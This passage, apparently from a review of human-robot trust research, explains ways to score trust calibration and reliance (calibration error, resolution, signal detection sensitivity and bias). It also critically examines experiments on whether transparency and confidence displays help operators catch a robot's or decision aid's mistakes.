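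It is better to ask people for an expected success rate, with a question such as "Out of the next 20 deliveries in this light, how many will the robot get right?" An answer of 16 means 80%, which the researcher can compare directly with the robot's record. The answer measures a belief about the robot, not a willingness to rely on it, but that belief is the part of trust that can be tested against the robot's performance.

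### Calibration error and resolution

Let $t_j$ be the success rate that a user expects in condition $j$, $a_j$ the robot's actual success rate there, and $w_j$ the share of tasks that occur in that condition. Two common ways to score calibration error are

$$\text{mean error} = \sum_j w_j\,(t_j - a_j) \qquad\qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \sum_j w_j\,|t_j - a_j|$$

The robot in the earlier example succeeds at 90% of tasks in good light, which make up three quarters of the total, and 50% of tasks in poor light. The user who expects 80% in every light underestimates it by 10 points in good light and overestimates it by 30 points in poor light. The mean error is 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 30 = 0, which looks perfect because the two mistakes cancel out. The mean absolute error is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 points.

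Resolution needs its own score. With two conditions, one can divide the difference in expectations by the difference in ability:

$$\text{resolution} = \frac{t_{\text{good}} - t_{\text{poor}}}{a_{\text{good}} - a_{\text{poor}}}$$

A score of 1 is ideal. This user scores 0/40 = 0, because their trust does not change with the light. The table compares them with three other users. All four would succeed at 70% of tasks by hand, know this, and use the robot whenever they expect it to do better.

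| Expected success in good and poor light | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Resolution | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 80% | 0 | 15 | 0 | 80% |
| 75% and 35% | −15 | 15 | 1 | 85% |
| 100% and 20% | 0 | 15 | 2 | 85% |
| 72% and 68% | −9 | 18 | 0.1 | 85% |

The user who expects 72% and 68% has the largest absolute error and almost no resolution, but still makes the right choice in both conditions because the user's own skill, 70%, happens to lie between the two expectations. A small change in that skill would make one of the choices wrong. No single number in the table predicts how well people will use the robot, so researchers should report the expectations for each condition alongside any summary.

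Researchers also need to define their summary measure of calibration. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports a calibration error of 33.20 for simulated teams with an unreliable robot. Mean trust was 73.23 and the task success rate was 33.41%, a gap of about 40 points, so the error apparently compares trust with something other than that success rate. The simulation included no people, and its results depend on the modellers' rules for trust.

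### How studies have scored calibration

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96 that tried to calibrate trust and took account of the system's ability. They excluded studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation. They also excluded many health care papers that tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do, which left only two medical papers.

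Most of the 96 papers checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This is a weak test, because a user who expects our robot to succeed at 82% of tasks in good light and 78% in poor light would pass despite overestimating its success rate in poor light by 28 percentage points.

Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and ability. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this to comparing groups, but a correlation does not depend on how much trust changes. With only two conditions, the user who expects 82% and 78% would have a perfect correlation. The "trust sensitivity" that Merritt and colleagues measured is closer to resolution, because it reflects how much a person's trust changes with reliability. They warn that a very sensitive user may be overreacting, as the user who expects 100% and 20% does.

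Another approach compares how much people rely on a machine with how much they ideally would. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check by hand or delegate to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the ideal number of images to delegate at each level of the aid's reliability. Someone who delegated more than that number might count as overtrusting the aid, and someone who delegated fewer as undertrusting it. But Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may delegate more simply to save themselves work. The method is also harder to use when a machine takes over the whole task, as an automated car does, because the person's only visible decision may be when to take back control.

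They conclude that trust and capability can't be compared directly because the two lie on different latent scales. That is true of questionnaire scores, but asking people how often they expect the robot to succeed avoids much of the problem.

Despite these weaknesses, the reviewed studies suggest that people distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones, though often not enough. In some, people overtrusted systems with low reliability and undertrusted those with high reliability, which is what low resolution would produce.

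### Scoring reliance on right and wrong advice

When a robot gives advice, researchers can score reliance directly by counting hits, where a person accepts right advice, and correct rejections, where they refuse wrong advice. Let $H$ be the share of right advice the person accepts and $F$ the share of wrong advice they accept. The correct rejection rate is then $1 - F$.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns these rates into two scores. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less sound to the person, who accepts it if it seems sound enough. The impressions that right advice makes form one bell curve, and those that wrong advice makes form another with the same spread. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective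 Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Bias, $c$, is the position of the person's cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to advice from AI systems:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area under the curve to its left, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) = 0.84$. A $d'$ of 0 means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative $c$ means they tend to accept advice, and a positive $c$ means they tend to refuse it.

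Suppose a search rover reports 200 rooms as empty and is right about 150 of them. The operator either accepts each report and moves on or rejects it and searches the room. Without a transparency display, the operator accepts 120 of the 150 correct reports and rejects 20 of the 50 wrong ones. With the display, the operator accepts 135 correct reports and still rejects 20 wrong ones.

| | Without display | With display | Accepting everything |
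| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Correct rejection rate | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 77.5% | 75% |
| $d'$ | 0.59 | 1.03 | undefined |
| $c$ | −0.55 | −0.77 | undefined |

The display raises the operator's accuracy by 7.5 points and nearly doubles $d'$, but the operator catches no more errors. With or without it, they leave 30 rooms with a survivor inside. Their accuracy with the display is only 2.5 points higher than that of someone who accepts every report without looking at it.

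The increase in $d'$ is still real. If an operator had only become more willing to accept reports, with $d'$ unchanged at 0.59, they would have caught only 24% of the errors by the time their hit rate reached 90%. The display let the operator accept more correct reports without missing more of the wrong ones. Since $d'$ can rise through a higher hit rate alone, a study should always report the hit and correct rejection rates with it.

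When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, $z$ is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction that replaces 0 with $0.5/n$ and 1 with $(n - 0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. The correction can mislead when errors are rare. If we correct each rate using its own number of reports, the operator who accepts everything gets a hit rate of 149.5/150 and a false acceptance rate of 49.5/50. Their $d'$ is then 0.39, although they did not distinguish right reports from wrong ones.

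The scores also depend on which decisions the researcher counts. If the operator already thought that 100 of the 150 empty rooms were empty, accepting the rover's reports on those rooms required no reliance on it. The other 20 of the 120 reports they accepted came from the remaining 50 rooms, so their hit rate is 80% overall but 40% for the rooms where the rover could change their mind. Berger and colleagues count only cases in which a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets, mostly on medical diagnosis and on judging texts or videos, people accepted 34% of the right advice and refused 80% of the wrong advice. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in sensitivity or bias when the AI also explained its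 advice.

Neither score measures how much each kind of mistake reduces performance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It measures the loss from relying too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. In the earlier example, the user who picked tasks for the robot at random did 7.5 points worse than the one who used it only in good light, and the whole loss came from choosing the wrong tasks.

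### Trust to ability, reliance to ability and trust to reliance

Trust can match ability without reliance matching it, and the reverse is also possible. Consider four users who are working in poor light, where the robot succeeds at 50% of tasks and they would succeed at 70%:

| User | Trust to ability | Trust to reliance | Reliance to ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects 50% and works by hand | Match | Match | Match |
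| Expects 50% but is tired and uses the robot | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Expects 80% but works by hand because of a company rule | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Expects 80% and uses the robot | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |

The tired user and the overtrusting user both use the robot, but transparency would affect them differently. A display showing that the robot performs poorly in low light might change the overtrusting user's mind, but the tired user already knows this.

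*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that many studies still depend on a single overall self-report.

In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose an experiment to measure all three relations. About 100 Americans would play an online game in which they sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with a robot agent called Otto. A practice round without Otto sets the belt speed so that each player can sort 80% of the pieces alone. Three rounds with Otto follow. It sorts 20% of its pieces in time in one round, 50% in another and 80% in another, in random order, and never misplaces a piece. Players begin each round with all the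 work and can hand any share of it to Otto at any moment. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and players report how much they trust Otto and their own ability.

The share of work is a percentage, so the researchers can track reliance as closely as trust. The self-confidence question could also help explain why a player who trusts Otto still keeps the work. The proposal reports no results yet, apart from a remark that reliance settled at a stable level in some pilot trials.

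A good match between reliance and ability is hard to define, because the best amount of reliance need not rise with Otto's ability, even though trust should. Giving an 80% Otto 80% of the work, for example, could be a mistake. Take a player who can sort up to 16 of every 20 pieces and misses any beyond that. If they hand 16 pieces to an 80% Otto, it sorts 12.8 on average and they sort the other four, for a total of 16.8. If they hand over only the four they would have missed, the total is 16 + 3.2 = 19.2. Four pieces is also the best number to give a 50% or a 20% Otto, since any of those four that Otto sorts add to the total. Real players may tire or sort better at a lower workload, so the researchers would need to measure how each player performs at different workloads before judging their reliance.

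### What counts as ability in new conditions

A robot's ability is its success rate over many attempts at the same task in the same conditions. Even several attempts leave a lot of doubt about this rate. If a robot succeeds in four trials out of five, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 38% to 96%, so a user who expects 60% may not be undertrusting the robot.

It can also be hard to say which conditions are the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) estimates a success rate for each task by running the robot's control software repeatedly with the robot and objects in different starting positions. One test changes only the wording of the command, to check whether the software's uncertainty rises as its success rate falls. If rewording a request can make a robot worse at a task, a success rate for "putting away the cup"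 may not apply to every way of asking for it. The test uses a rank correlation, which measures whether the uncertainty ranks tasks correctly but not whether the robot succeeds 80% of the time when its predicted success rate is 80%.

For a task that the robot has never tried, a user can consult its record on similar tasks or its own estimate of how well it will do. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, 31 participants preferred the record and 30 preferred the estimates. Nineteen said the record's value depended on how similar the tasks were. The "estimates" in this study were the robots' measured success rates, so trusting them was safer than trusting a real robot's guesses would be.

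When the robot encounters fog for the first time, it seems best to score the user's expectation of its success in two ways. The first score compares that expectation with the success rate measured in later tests, which shows how much danger the user was in. The second compares it with the best estimate the user could have made from the available information, which shows whether they judged well. If the robot's maker had tested it only in clear air, a large error on the first score and a small one on the second would point to missing information. Transparency might supply that information if anyone had it.

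A robot's ability also changes over time. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that its software may improve while its user still remembers what it could do on the first day, or its hardware may wear out while uneventful use makes the user more confident. They therefore recommend comparing the robot's ability with people's beliefs about it over repeated use.

A user who always avoids the tasks a robot does badly may never discover that it has improved. Collins and Juvina (2021) argue in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* that brief departures from calibrated trust are critical for lasting success in strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Most robots are not opponents in a game, but there is a similar case for occasionally giving a robot a low-stakes task that it would probably fail. A score based on that task alone would count this as misuse, even if the user learned that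 a new camera had fixed the problem.

### When accepting some errors is right

Accepting more of an AI's advice can be right even though it means accepting more of its mistakes. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time. People would have done better by accepting more of the AI's advice, even without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

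The severity of each kind of mistake also matters. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes how the benefits and harms of the outcomes determine where the cutoff should be. Suppose refusing a right report counts as a loss of 1 and accepting a wrong one as a loss of $k$. Over the 200 rover reports, the operator with the display refuses 15 right reports and accepts 30 wrong ones, for a total loss of $15 + 30k$. Accepting everything gives a loss of $50k$, and refusing everything gives a loss of 150. The smallest loss therefore comes from accepting everything if $k$ is below 0.75, from the operator's own judgement if $k$ is between 0.75 and 4.5, and from refusing everything if $k$ is above 4.5.

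If a cleaning robot wrongly reports that a room is clean, a little dust remains, while checking may mean a walk upstairs. Here $k$ could easily be below 0.75, in which case a user with the same hit and correct rejection rates should stop checking. For the search rover, a wrong report may lead to a death, while a needless search may take a few minutes, so $k$ is far above 4.5 and the operator should search every room if there is time.

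An operator with the display could also become more cautious. If $d'$ stayed at 1.03 and the operator accepted only 80% of the right reports, they would catch 57% of the wrong ones. This lowers accuracy from 77.5% to about 74%, but it is the better policy once $k$ exceeds about 1.7. An experimenter who ranks displays by accuracy alone is assuming that $k$ is 1, and would prefer the display with which operators leave more survivors behind.

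## Experiments in which robots show their state and reasoning

When a robot shows its reasoning, an operator can check how it reached a recommendation and, in principle, catch its mistakes. Suppose planning software recommends a drone over a boat for a search because the drone will arrive sooner, but the software has not accounted for a thunderstorm on the drone's route. If the screen shows only the recommendation, the operator has to work out both arrival times to discover the mistake. A more transparent screen also lists the delays the software has added to each journey. The operator can see that the storm is missing, work out that the drone would arrive after the boat, and send the boat.

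The operator can correct a mistake only if four steps succeed. The fault has to be visible, and a missing storm is visible only to someone who can compare the list with a map that includes it. The operator then has to notice the gap and judge whether it changes the answer. A storm that delays the drone by five minutes doesn't matter if the drone would have arrived twenty minutes before the boat. Finally, the operator has to override the recommendation, which is impossible if time has run out or there is no boat to send. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the operator corrects $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the mistakes.

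Accepting good advice is much easier than refusing bad advice. An operator who follows every suggestion without checking it will be right whenever the software is right. A clearer display might therefore lead people to accept more right advice without refusing more wrong advice, as in the example of the rover's reports on empty rooms.

### Accepting or refusing a recommended vehicle

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants command a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer. For every mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Each participant worked at three levels of transparency. More transparency improved their performance without slowing their responses. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance and trust calibration but also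 meant more work and slower responses. Mercado and colleagues concluded that people can have the benefits without these drawbacks.

Participants' trust ratings rose too, but that alone does not show that their trust became better calibrated.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) used a similar task and scored responses to right and wrong advice separately. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two vehicles, which could travel by air, land or water. They weighed how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would burn, and the importance of these criteria changed from mission to mission. Conditions such as rain, marked by symbols on a map, affected a vehicle only if they were on its route. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds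 to accept it or choose the other. After each mission, they learned whether the Recommender's advice and their own choice had been right.

The Recommender was right in 75% of missions, and participants knew that it was only "reasonably reliable". They did 100 missions with each of two displays. The low-transparency display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each criterion. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, and a bar chart of how much it had added to or subtracted from the scores for each condition it took into account.

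Every mistake was visible on the second display. If the Recommender overlooked rain, the chart lacked the rain symbol, and if it miscalculated the effect of the rain, the chart showed the wrong number. The map always showed the correct symbols and numbers. The researchers had already done the first step for participants, who only had to compare the chart with the map. The approximate means in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* are as follows.

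| | Low transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused (correct rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, $c$ | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the difference in how often participants refused wrong advice. In 100 missions, participants with the more transparent display accepted about four more of the 75 correct recommendations. With either display, participants accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones.

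As with the rover's display, the higher hit rate accounts for the changes in both $d'$ and $c$, so the stronger bias towards agreeing is less concerning than it sounds. If people had only become more willing to agree, the correct rejection rate would have fallen to about 63%.

Still, participants could have caught many more mistakes. All 25 wrong recommendations came with a visible error. So did a tenth of the right ones, because the researchers had included errors too small to change the answer, to discourage participants from refusing advice whenever they saw a flaw. Someone who refused every recommendation with a visible error would have caught all 25 wrong ones, lost only seven or eight right ones, and scored about 92%. Participants scored about 86%. Either they did not notice the errors or they noticed them and thought they didn't matter. The researchers recorded only the final choice,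 so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

The experiment also leaves open whether trust became better matched to ability. Participants rated their trust once with each display, on a scale of agreement, and the Recommender was equally reliable throughout. Their average rating stayed below the middle of the scale, which may have been quite sensible. In 20 practice missions without advice, they had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time, so they were already more accurate than the Recommender. With its advice and the less transparent display, they did no better than that, although they decided two or three seconds faster. (About half the participants also saw how confident the Recommender was in each recommendation, which made no overall difference.)

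### When people check less

The participants may have taken their answers straight from the bar chart. Reading the Recommender's scores is quicker than calculating them from the map, which would explain the faster decisions. It also gives the right answer whenever the scores are right, which would explain the higher hit rate. But when the Recommender has missed the rain, the chart contains the same mistake, so participants who rely on it are no better protected than they were without it.

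*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that directly measured how much people checked a decision aid's advice. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but they were charged for using it. Those with the more transparent aid verified its advice less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

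Loft and his colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is fair in their experiment because participants avoided the charge for checking without making worse decisions. But this is not the effect designers usually hope transparency will have, since people took the additional information as a reason to investigate less. By contrast, participants checked more and refused more of the wrong advice when a wrong decision cost them more money.

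In another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), transparency was harmful. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that it made participants more inclined to agree with the automation and lowered both their correct rejection rate and their sensitivity. The fall in sensitivity matters most, because a greater inclination to agree would not by itself have caused it.

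The US Army report *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) describes two experiments on complacency, the tendency to stop checking automation that seems to be working. In one, seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect. In the other, it made people less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent. People may find it easiest to go along with the agent when a detail is ambiguous, as the age of a weather report can be.

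### Does transparency help people tell a good aid from a poor one?

The experiments described so far give little information about calibration because each participant worked with an aid of constant reliability. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) varied both reliability and transparency across four groups, with 193 participants in total. The automated aid, called the Recommender, was reliable in either 65% or 90% of 120 missions and had either a medium-transparency or a high-transparency display. Both displays gave the Recommender's final scores, but only the high-transparency one showed how the scores were calculated.

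People trusted the reliable version more than the unreliable one, with average ratings of 3.14 and 2.30 out of 5. If transparency improves calibration, this difference should be larger with the more transparent display, but it was not significantly larger. Transparency also did not raise trust overall.

One reason may be that participants hardly needed the display to judge the Recommender's overall reliability. The researchers had told them beforehand that it was either highly reliable or only reasonably reliable, and participants learned after every mission whether its advice had been right. People can estimate average reliability from such feedback without understanding the calculations. A display could still help them identify the particular missions in which the Recommender was wrong, and so improve their reliance within each group.

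The results were mixed. The high-transparency display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%. With the medium-transparency display, people with the less reliable Recommender scored fewer hits than people with the more reliable one, but with the high-transparency display the difference was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency kept people from rejecting good advice merely because the Recommender was often wrong.

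Their unusual definition of a hit weakens this conclusion. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and they scored a hit only if they accepted right advice and also judged the information correctly. Someone who accepted the right vehicle but wrongly said that the information was faulty had relied on the Recommender appropriately, yet this counted as a miss. The one display that showed the calculations probably made the accuracy question easier, so some of the improvement may be in answers to that question and not in reliance. The strict definition does have the advantage of stopping people from earning hits by accepting everything.

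Transparency did not affect the correct rejection rate overall. With the high-transparency display, people refused 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people look less closely at a display when the automation has a good record. That can be a sensible use of time, as Moray argued about monitoring, but the evidence that people did so here is weak. The more reliable Recommender gave each person at most twelve wrong recommendations, and the effect of reliability on correct rejections did not differ significantly between the two displays.

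### Letting users choose what to see

People may pay more attention to information they have asked for than to information that is always on the screen. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this, with 73 and 88 students. Each student completed 150 missions with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. In 50 missions, students could choose between the low-transparency and high-transparency displays. In the other 100, the researchers chose the display.

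The students chose high transparency in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although choosing it brought no penalty or delay. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it and 16 always did. Most preferred it for missions they considered difficult. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of the missions for which they chose it at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Raising the penalty for a wrong decision had no significant effect on their choice.

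Letting students choose the display did not make them more accurate than either fixed display did. Part of the reason may be that they chose based on the mission's difficulty, while the display is most valuable when the Recommender is wrong. A mission can look easy to a student even though the Recommender has missed the one condition that matters. In the first experiment, students also had to choose before they saw the recommendation, so they could not wait to see whether the advice looked strange before asking for an explanation. In the second, they could ask at any time, but having the choice still did not help significantly.

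More surprisingly, the fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment as a whole. In the second experiment, it made no difference to people who used it in the first 50 missions, but people who used it in the last 50 had better sensitivity than those who used the low-transparency display in those missions. Students may have needed most of the session to learn to read the charts.

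Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments with uncrewed vehicles, including these two. High transparency raised the hit rate, $d'$ and trust on average, and made decisions faster. It also increased the bias towards agreeing with the aid, but did not improve the correct rejection rate. The result from the 200-mission experiment was therefore typical of the group's work. The group's more transparent displays made people trust the aid more, and helped them use it better almost entirely by leading them to accept more of its good advice.

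### Explaining an unexpected action

In the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, people can refuse the advice, but a robot may also do something unexpected, and explain why, while a person is already depending on it. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied this with 82 participants in a virtual military mission. Each participant followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter was due to drop supplies, and on the way counted barrels that might contain bombs. In a training mission, the robot took the planned route over a bridge. In the main mission, it left that route and headed for the riverbed.

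For half the participants, the robot took a detour without saying anything. For the others, it announced that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. Half the participants later read that the team had crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, and the other half read that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness four times during the mission, on a seven-point scale that covered its ability, benevolence and integrity. The silent robot's rating fell after the turn, while the explaining robot's stayed about the same, which left a gap of 1.2 points. At the end, participants whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. The outcome had about the same effect whether or not the robot had explained itself.

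Kox and colleagues present stable trust as a success because the explanation kept trust from falling over a misunderstanding. Whether trust should have stayed stable depends on whether the detour was a good idea, which the explanation did not help participants judge. The robot used the same words before a successful crossing as before a failed one, and participants could not see the river when the robot turned, so they could not check its claim. In this experiment, the explanation therefore raised trust before the outcome equally whether the robot was about to succeed or fail, without making trust better matched to what the robot would achieve.

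The participants' response is defensible, though. A robot that suddenly leaves its route may have broken down, and a relevant explanation is some evidence that it hasn't, provided that malfunctioning robots usually can't give one. The experiment could not test this because the robot never malfunctioned. A better test would use a robot that sometimes left its route for a good reason and sometimes because of a fault, and that generated its explanation from the real cause. The explanations would improve calibration if they preserved trust when the robot had a good reason and lowered it when the robot had a fault.

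Participants' trust responded to the outcome, as it should. However, the explaining robot still had an average advantage of 0.8 points at the end, and the researchers found no sign that failure removed it. This is a little odd, because the robot that failed had also given an explanation that turned out to be wrong. Participants may have given it credit for keeping them informed, which is a good quality in a teammate but doesn't justify following it across the next river.

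The ratings also cannot show whether people would have relied on the robot, because participants had to stay close to it whatever they thought. Only the transparent robot spoke, and people may respond to a voice as well as to what it says. Kox and colleagues answer that the same robot's routine updates in the training mission had no effect on trust. This makes it unlikely that the voice alone explains the result, and suggests that people value a robot's reasons mainly when it does something they did not expect.

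More information does not always raise trust. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated version of the robot that Chen's group had designed to accompany soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw both, plus its projections and uncertainty. Trust, measured on a version of the Jian scale, rose during the experiment only in the second group. The three groups did about equally well on questions testing their understanding of the situation.

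The second group's trust thus rose without any measurable gain in understanding, though with about 15 people per group the experiment could easily have missed one. The third group's result could mean that trust was better calibrated, if the projections and uncertainty made people aware of the robot's limits, but the researchers didn't test this by comparing trust with how well the robot performed. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) summarizes work on this robot and on a system for managing several vehicles. It reports that users calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased, but the 2015 experiment gives little support to that claim.

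### Professional operators

Most of these participants were students with no experience of the task. Professionals may find it easier to judge whether a fault matters. A ship's navigator who sees that a collision-avoidance system has overlooked a fishing boat already knows the possible consequences, while a student has to work them out from rules learned that morning. Professionals may also know which parts of a display deserve attention.

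Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, is about navigators supervising ships that steer themselves to avoid collisions. He first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they need, then developed a display in workshops with five. In an experiment with 34 navigators, transparency affected their awareness of the situation and their performance, but not their workload. Designing the display around what navigators look for may have helped, because such a display is more likely to reveal the faults they would act on.

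Studies in other professions have also generally found that transparency improves performance, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. These studies use experts and more realistic tasks. They include a 2021 study of nuclear power plant control by Skraaning and Jamieson, and studies of navigation and of people supervising automated driving. Their findings are important evidence for transparency because its benefits might have been limited to students and simple tasks.

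Professionals can perform better without catching more wrong advice. As Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out, experts in these studies often supervise automation and intervene when necessary, rather than accept or reject individual recommendations. A navigator could do better because the display makes the ship's next turn easier to anticipate, even if the system never makes a mistake. To test error detection, researchers would need to introduce faults and count how many the professionals catch.

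The cause of an improvement is also harder to identify in realistic settings. Redesigning the displays in a control room may change who does which task and how the team works together, so better results need not come from seeing the automation's reasoning. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft advise care with transparency in navigation and other work where operators must decide quickly. The few seconds a student loses by reading a chart slowly matter little in an experiment, but a similar delay could leave a navigator without enough time for a safe turn.

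### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Reviewers of these experiments disagree on how much transparency helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments and finds an overall trend towards a benefit. It concludes that transparency shows promise for situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, but it does not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens also supports the view that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

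Rajabiyazdi was dissatisfied with narrative reviews, so *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined the results of ten studies statistically. It could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

That result is compatible with a trend towards benefit. Failing to establish an improvement is different from showing that there is none, especially when the effect varies a lot between studies. Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but that its true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. The standard error of the average of ten studies is then

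$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2 + 0.3^2}{10}} \approx 0.18$$

If the ten studies happened to average exactly 0.3, the 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.66. It includes zero, so a careful analyst could not conclude that transparency helps on average. Yet the true effect would be positive in nearly three quarters of tasks, and a reader who went through the studies one by one would probably notice a beneficial trend. (These figures are invented, but they show how both kinds of review could be right.)

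The effect of transparency probably varies with the situation and the display. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, participants had the information they needed to check the advice, while the people following Kox's robot did not. Some displays show the automation's reasoning in charts that people can read at a glance, and others use text. Van de Merwe and his co-reviewers found that results depended on the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had integrated the added information into the main display. An average over such different cases does little to predict whether any particular display will work.

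The choice of studies also affects the pooled result. The analysis of six experiments found a clear benefit partly because they used nearly the same task and similar displays, which left less variation to obscure it. The analysis also seems to leave out the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found worse sensitivity with more transparency, whereas all four of the earlier experiments in the pool had found better sensitivity. Leaving it out may be justified if its task was too different. Even so, the pooled result describes how one family of displays performs and is weaker evidence about other displays.

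Reviewers may also disagree because they measure different things. Speed, understanding and accurate decisions can all count as performance, and transparency may improve one without the others. Accuracy itself combines accepting good advice with refusing bad advice. In the 200-mission experiment, participants refused about 10.5 right recommendations per 100 missions with the less transparent display and 6.75 with the more transparent one. They accepted about seven wrong ones per 100 missions with either display. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the total falls from 17.5 to 13.75, or by 21%. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as serious as refusing a right one, the weighted total falls from 80.5 to 76.75, or by only 5%.

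## Experiments in which robots state how sure they are

In the 200-mission experiment, the more transparent display made every mistake visible, but students still accepted about a quarter of the wrong recommendations. Telling people how likely a mistake is may work better than showing them where to find it. A confidence display marks the cases in which the robot is more likely to fail, so the user can check those or take them over and leave the rest to the robot.

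A robot's confidence in a single case is different from its overall reliability. A user who is told by the maker that a robot succeeds at 80% of its tasks can decide whether to use it in general, but not which tasks to do themselves. If the robot reports a 50% chance of success on a particular task, the user can compare that with their own chances. Stating confidence also differs from warning about uncertainty in the environment, for example that fog may slow a vehicle by an unknown amount. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that such a warning shows that the inputs to the calculation are uncertain, but not how likely the final advice is to be right. The user still has to work out whether the fog could change the answer.

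Researchers do not always distinguish between these ideas. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) argues that earlier studies define such terms in contradictory ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

### What a confidence report is worth

The robot in the earlier example succeeds at 90% of tasks in good light and 50% in poor light, while its user succeeds at 70% in any light. If the robot reports these figures accurately, the user no longer needs to judge the light. They take over whenever the robot reports a figure below 70%, and overall success rises from 80% to 85%.

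More generally, let the robot report low confidence in a share $q$ of its tasks and succeed at a fraction $a_L$ of them, while the user would succeed at a fraction $p_H$. Compared with always relying on the robot, taking over the low-confidence tasks changes overall success by

$$q\,(p_H - a_L)$$

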